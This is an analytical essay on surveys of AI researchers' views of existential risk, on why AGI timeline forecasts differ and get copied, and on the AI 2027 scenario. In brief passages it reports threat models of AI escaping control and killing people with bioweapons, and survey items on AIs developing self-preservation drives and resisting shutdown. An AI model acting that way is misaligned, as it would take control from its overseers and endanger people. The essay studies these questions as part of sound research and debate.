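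An open question that allows only one answer understates how many respondents hold each concern. The same respondents also saw a list of possible harms and could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In answer to the open question, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. The 3.4% figure for existential risk therefore does not show that nearly all AI researchers dismiss it, just as the 8.8% figure does not show that more than nine in ten are unconcerned about misinformation.

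O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, though the question left AGI undefined. People can expect AGI and still worry most about current harms, such as criminal use of chatbots. However, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to write about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't).

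### How one researcher can give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and be certain that it is already spreading false information. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she says 10%. If UCL asks what one thing worries her most, she may well say misinformation, just as truthfully, because it is happening now and she can picture doing something about it. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% might name it as the biggest worry, because nothing else on the list would be as bad.

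A good number of real researchers must think like the one in the example. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of the 1,345 people who answered a question about misinformation said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts picked those people at random, so about 38% of them should also have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The two groups have to overlap by at least

$$38\% + 86\% - 100\% = 24\%.$$

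At least about a quarter of respondents must have both taken misinformation seriously and given a probability of 10% or more to an outcome like extinction. A similar calculation applies across the two surveys. If both had reached the same researchers, with 38% giving at least 10% and only 3.4% naming existential risk first, then at least 34.6% would have given at least 10% but named a different worry first.

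### Choosing a figure to quote

Using the AI Impacts survey alone, a writer can accurately report a median of 5%, a mean of 9% or, from the basic version of the extinction question, a mean of 16%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), an essay by a concerned author, instead reports the share of researchers who gave at least 10%. It puts that share at 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question, and adds that most respondents were optimistic.

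Other writers have been less careful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the news headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim presents a median as a shared opinion and omits that the survey question also covered disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in the AI Impacts document that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it is only a small part. TIME's article *Katja Grace* reported that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, when 70% of them did.

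Sceptics also have a favourite headline, "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". It comes from an article by Karanam, who coded most of the answers to the UCL survey. Karanam is more cautious in the article itself, writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group was worried about controlling advanced AI.

Each side could also find support in the survey the other side favours, but rarely looks there. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely, a result well suited to the sceptics' case. They also asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

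That last result may be badly out of date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The questions were different, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. But the 2023 respondents gave their views less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and anyone who quotes them today should give the date.

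### Who answered and who didn't

Most of the researchers who received either invitation ignored it. If everyone who ignored the AI Impacts survey would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the share of all invited researchers giving 10% or more would be about 6%. If they would all have given 10% or more, the share would be about 91%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule them out, so it matters whether the people who took part differ from those who didn't.

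A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought it probably over-represents researchers who are concerned about AI risk, because those who aren't may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, which is the best evidence against such a bias. Only 10.3% said they had given it a great deal of thought, so there were too few committed safety researchers to produce the result. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few quit when extinction came up.

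This deals well with the suspicion that enthusiasts flooded the survey, but less well with the fact that some sceptics refused to take part on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people could be about 10% of those who didn't respond. If that is right, and they would all have answered close to zero while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would fall only from 38% to about 35%.

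The UCL survey has a lower response rate, and the paper describes no comparable checks on who did not respond, though O'Donovan and colleagues say some self-selection is likely. AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. This is probably because the team kept only people who had ticked a consent box.

The surveys also use different definitions of an AI researcher. AI Impacts invited people who had published at highly selective venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have had other priorities. UCL's sample included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so it provides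 fairly little evidence about the companies that build the most powerful systems.

Self-selection distorts results far more than either sampling problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Some of the difference may come from the altered wording and the two years between the surveys, but an event about AI and extinction mostly attracts people who think the subject is worth their time.

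### The dispute over funding and framing

The AI Impacts survey received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Critics suspect that the funding affected the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies the movement's publicity efforts, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they thought it crowded out other problems.

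Grace replies that AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work is easy to find. She also says that much of the budget went to paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. She adds that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. This is a decent answer to the charge that somebody skewed the results. But funders can influence a debate by choosing which questions to pay for, even if researchers ask them honestly. Grace thinks at least one survey should ask this question, which is hard to dispute.

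The UCL researchers also had a point of view. They study the relationship between science and society, and they argue in their paper that policymakers should concentrate on present risks instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Each survey's design suited its researchers' idea of what matters, which is a good reason to read both rather than dismiss either.

The objections to the wording are more serious than the ones about money. Dietterich complained that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He is right about the question with five outcomes, but the three versions of the extinction question did not require this assumption and produced similar or higher figures. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.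 That is true of two of the three versions, but respondents gave a slightly higher answer to the one that specified a cause.

Nobody has fully answered the worry that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react the same way, because someone who means one in a million would probably type 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and because respondents who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher figures. These points are sensible, but the direct test would be to give some of the researchers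 the lightning example, and AI Impacts hasn't reported doing so.

Dietterich also doubts that many respondents did a careful risk analysis, and Grace more or less agrees. AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records, give much lower figures. Grace defends the survey mainly on the grounds that it disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The open letters disprove it too, but the survey shows that the worry is common. The survey is much weaker evidence that the real probability is 5%.

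### Field's explanation of why experts disagree

Field measured what experts believe about AI and how well they know the safety literature, to try to find out why one researcher says 0% and another says 50%. Neither large survey explains this difference. Field invited 1,090 people, mainly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each professional group.

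| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
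| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Writers concerned about AI risk are likely to quote the last line, sometimes as 78%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But 43% of the same people said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a person can think an engineer ought to be concerned about a bridge collapsing and also think newspapers exaggerate how often bridges collapse.

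Field found two clusters of belief. People in the "controllable tool" cluster expect AIs to have no goals of their own, play down the risks and tend to want AGI sooner. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. The clusters are tendencies rather than two separate groups of people. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

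The least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts, and this finding has attracted the most interest. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

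That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A few unusual respondents could produce much of that. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Their nine averages in the table are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people who know all the terms and are very worried would pull the correlation in the direction Field found, even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

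The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think it is nonsense. People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know the term. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%, so unfamiliarity doesn't generally lead researchers to dismiss the risk.

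Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Sceptics could use the same reasoning to argue that this concern may come from not understanding how the systems work. Anyone who rejects that inference has reason to doubt the original one too.

Testing whether knowledge changes minds requires giving people information and seeing whether their views change, which Field did on a small scale. Participants read one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, divided among four texts that each took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment could only have detected a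 very large effect.

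## Why people disagree about timelines and copy one another's forecasts

AI researchers disagree about when powerful AI will arrive at least as widely as about whether it will be dangerous, and some of the disagreement about timing comes from how surveys word the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is almost entirely an effect of wording.

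### When forecasters differ only in words

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. One journalist could write that she sees a one-in-four chance of AGI within about two years, and another that she thinks it probably won't exist in 2034. Both would be right, but readers of the two articles would put her on opposite sides of the debate about timelines.

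According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher with a reputation for long timelines, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to outdo every human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a reputation for short timelines, puts the chance of the same event before 2029 above 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the two on his podcast, expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

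A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Their mode is the year they think most likely. AI could take another century but can't arrive before today, so forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mode before the median. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was 2028, but his median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

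People with the same median forecast may also expect different systems. If two people both say 2035, but one means software that could do most office jobs and the other means AI that outperforms the best experts at everything, the second person expects much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that a timeline might measure. Among them are dates that could be years apart: when AI research no longer needs people, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead.

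Assumptions tend to get lost when people quote a forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group now led by Kokotajlo, announced that its dates assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's earlier notes had implied that the dates allowed for such delays, although some of the team had been assuming there would be none. Companies can be even vaguer. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but as Redwood Research pointed out in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it is unclear how probable the company thinks this is.

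### When they differ about the world

Some forecasters think today's methods will lead to AGI, while others think something essential is missing. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still cited that figure in October 2026. But researchers have recently been poor judges of what current methods can't do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

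A sceptic can accept those results and still expect a long wait. Developers can train a system on mathematics by letting it make millions of attempts and checking the answers automatically, but they can't train one that way to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and still disagree about what the benchmarks show.

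The disagreement that affects forecasts most is over whether AI can speed up its own development. If AI makes AI research faster, the resulting systems may make it faster again, and decades of progress could fit into a few years. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for signs of this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

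Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed these findings and then had second thoughts. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. And the staff's own reports of how much AI helped them, which reached 12 times in informal polls, are hard to believe. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. That follows if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, since a team working seven times as fast would then be worth one 49 times as large. When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of

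$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-0.4}} \approx 1.3.$$

The OpenAI researchers were comparing the newest AI with an older model, not with having no AI, so 1.3 understates the total, though it is still far below seven. Tadepalli's more important objection is that METR studied only whether AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that it will, but think that AI would then have to gather data slowly in every other field before it could surpass experts there.

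Forecasters also disagree about how fast the economy will adopt AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect adoption to take decades because organisations change slowly. So far there is evidence for both sides. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July, but AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Slow adoption should reassure people worried about their jobs much more than people worried about an AI takeover, because an AI company could automate its own research before most other businesses had changed anything.

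Finally, people choose different stretches of history to extrapolate. Someone who starts with the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s, both of which ended in disappointment, will discount today's predictions, while someone who starts in 2024, when progress sped up, will expect major advances very soon. Todd couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and underestimated progress. Superforecasters underestimated it even more. Their habit of giving weight to the long run of history has worked well in geopolitics, but it leads them to predict advances too late whenever a trend accelerates.

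### How a few opinions become many

Most people who have a timeline didn't work it out for themselves. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which sensible people who learn from one another can all end up wrong. In a simple example, people announce in turn whether they expect AGI soon or late, and each has private evidence that is right two times out of three. If the first two say "soon", the third should say "soon" even if her own evidence points to "late", because it is one piece of evidence against two. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people's forecasts can rest on the evidence of the first two.

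The first two forecasters are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two, provided that people follow their own evidence when the overall evidence is evenly balanced. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, whereas a majority vote of a thousand people using only their own evidence would almost never be wrong. (This differs from an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a danger seem more real.) People who publish a full forecast with reasons reveal more than "soon" or "late", which makes a strict cascade less likely, but "median 2040" with no explanation doesn't reveal much more.

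Copying is usually partial, and there is a simple formula for what it costs. Suppose $n$ people forecast the same date, their errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two people's errors is $r$. Averaging the forecasts leaves an error with variance

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)r\right]}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasts would have an error with variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent opinions:

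$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, 100 forecasts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Another 900 forecasters of the same kind would add less than 0.1 to that total, because it can never exceed $1/r$, but one person with separate evidence would add far more.

Nobody can measure $r$, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AGI dates until AGI arrives, so 0.3 is only an illustration. On smaller questions, $r$ looks high. Todd compared the forecasts of superforecasters, AI experts and the general public with 18 months of progress, and all three groups mostly erred in the same direction. This could happen without copying if the groups relied on the same misleading evidence.

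In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people on the EA Forum and LessWrong were treating one another's timelines as independent when most of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, repetition would make the community overconfident, and groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke proposed that people say where their timelines come from. They might say, for example, that they defer to a particular researcher because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they spent half an hour putting their own guesses into somebody else's model.

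Clarke then asked forum users whom they deferred to, and 91 replied in October 2022. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose long report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power AGI would need. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Clarke treated Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one cluster because their views rest on similar arguments.

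These results only partly support the suspicion. Clarke found more variety than expected, and more people who claimed to have worked out their own view, but wondered whether some said so because "it's cool". The respondents were volunteers, and they decided for themselves how much thinking made a borrowed view their own. Some of the people named less often may themselves have been deferring to Cotra, in which case the survey understates the copying.

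AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, both professional forecasters, have given over the years.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
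| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart when the two published a scenario together in 2025. Lifland attributes most of his changes to evidence, such as AI doing better on tests than he had predicted, but he thinks his move from 2038 to 2035 came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument Lifland helped to develop. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose a slower figure for one trend than the data suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. Both men are unusually open about this influence, as Clarke wanted, but counting them as two independent experts still counts some of the same evidence twice.

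Deference is sometimes unavoidable. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Many people shortened their timelines after reading the assessment, relying on METR's judgement of documents they couldn't see.

### Money, respectability and belonging

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that predictions that AGI is near attract money and attention to companies that seem about to build it and organisations that promise to make it safe, so people in the field have a motive to believe them. She was especially suspicious of organisations that keep their reasons for a near date secret on the grounds that publishing them would speed up AI. Anthropic gave METR a similar reason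 for its redactions, saying they removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but outsiders still can't check what was withheld, which is the problem Taylor complained about.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that "scam" is the wrong word for the honest opinions of people who may be unconsciously biased. A motive for making a claim is also not evidence that the claim is false. More recent critics have repeated the charge more bluntly. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the technology writer Paris Marx, who calls AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes companies' products. Wennerberg, another outsider, disagrees and presumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

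People can also be drawn to distant dates. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people avoid treating AGI as near because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they wait for a signal that makes it respectable. Some anecdotes support this. When Wennerberg asked at one of Marx's book events why people worried about extinction have so little to do with people protesting against data centres, the audience laughed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Lifland used to discount near dates because he assumed that the people who go into AI safety are the ones inclined to believe them.

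Todd's scores give a rough idea of which bias has been larger. Company leaders, who have the most obvious financial motive, were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Events they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Everyone else tended to expect progress to be slower than it was, especially superforecasters, who gain little from hype. Commercial incentives may well have pulled company forecasts towards early dates, but discounting every near date as hype would have made a forecaster less accurate over this period. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he marks his own forecasts down. The scores also mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, not AGI.

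A timeline can also signal which group a person belongs to, and Yudkowsky complained that people swapped timelines this way at parties. If people use timelines as signals, they should be reluctant to change a date that their friends share, and quicker to accept evidence for it than against it. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's findings "suspiciously asymmetric", with a rush towards near dates and little interest in evidence pointing the other way. But Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly pushed their dates back during 2025, when nearer ones would have suited their reputation better. Friends who read the same papers will also converge, even without any wish to belong. There is decent evidence that people's timelines move towards those of the people around them, but the evidence that they use timelines to signal membership of a group is mostly anecdotal. Testing that would take an experiment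 like Kahan's, with people judging an identical argument attributed to authors with different timelines.

### AI 2027

The best-known timeline of recent years, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons by 2030, and in the other the developers slow down in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to make claims definite enough for others to check. But as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the more detail a scenario contains, the less likely it is to come true as written.

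The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though they still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In January 2026 newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back the date by which AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that such articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model, and that they presented a result based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. In October 2026 Voss was still writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, when it had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

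A more serious challenge came in June 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who went through the mathematics behind the forecast. One of its models extrapolated the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10T.$$

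With a first doubling of five months, AI could therefore handle tasks of any length within 50 months, whatever length it could handle at the start. Ten doublings would take about 33 months and twenty about 44, so starting with AI that could only handle tasks a thousandth as long would delay the result by less than a year. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that doublings keep getting faster, and titotal argued that the evidence for this was weak. Titotal also showed that a graph the forecasters had publicised didn't match what their model typically produced.

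The forecasters conceded the point about the graph, apologised, and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They defended other choices, including a guess at the highest score AI could reach on one benchmark, as better than no estimate. Lifland then moved his median to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, and the team built a new one. His own dates had been later than the original model's output because he never fully trusted it. The episode is a good example of criticism working, but the scenario had already been famous for two months, which shows how little most readers had checked it.

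Events have followed the AI 2027 scenario more closely than many critics expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The best score on a leading programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, and the gaps between leading American companies were much smaller than the predicted three to nine months. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The clearest error was the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened.

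The authors did this grading themselves. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he bases this mainly on the same 70–90% estimate, so his verdict adds less evidence than it seems to. In the one comparison he makes himself, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. None of this tests the most important part of the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes control.

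### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have returned to roughly their original date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group then took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this slightly below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to one report. That worry seems fair, because METR's figure with other companies' models included was 1.4, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

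Larger groups give later dates. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave the latest date in the table.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | probably in 2027 | no deliberate slowdown |
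| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | no deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | none reported |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 | none reported |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | no major disruption to science |

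The forecasts span about 20 years, and different milestones explain only some of that range. The survey's milestone is harder than the AI Futures Project's because it includes physical tasks, but easier because it compares machines with human workers in general rather than top experts. The researchers also answered in 2023, before most of the progress that the other forecasters have seen. Different assumptions explain little of the range, because the survey's respondents also had to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work.

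People who build AI tend to expect faster progress than the public does. In Todd's comparison, the public was among the groups that underestimated recent progress most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Staff at AI companies work with unreleased models, so they may know more about what is coming. They also have a financial interest in their company's success, and they hear one another's predictions every day.

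Patel is the most prominent person to have changed sides recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives his reasons at length, chiefly the progress in mathematics and what it implies for AI research, so he is not simply deferring to others. But he also relies on METR's findings, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. Readers who already take the AI Futures Project's forecast into account should therefore count Patel's change of mind as much less than a second opinion.

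## How disagreement turns into camps

People who copy one another's forecasts end up with similar views, but copying doesn't explain why they come to dislike people with different ones. One explanation is social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. They held that people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and so want their own group to compare well with others.

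Tajfel found that people will favour almost any group they are put in. In an experiment published in 1970, he told schoolboys in Bristol that he was grouping them by whether they preferred Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, but he assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys favoured their own group, and often chose to give it less money if that put it further ahead of the other group.

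A view can become a sign of group membership in the same way, as a short timeline can among friends who all expect AGI soon. One person's opinion has almost no effect on whether AI turns out to be dangerous, but that person can quickly lose friends over it. Still, the boys in Tajfel's experiments had nothing to argue about, while people who disagree about AI can have reasons for anger that are unrelated to group membership, such as believing that a company is risking everyone's life or that campaigners are delaying a cure for cancer.

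### The camps in 2026

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, divides the participants into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Its doomers include Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Amodei and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Its accelerationists include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. It also lists LeCun with them. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon make up the middle, since they talk about safety while building as fast as they can.

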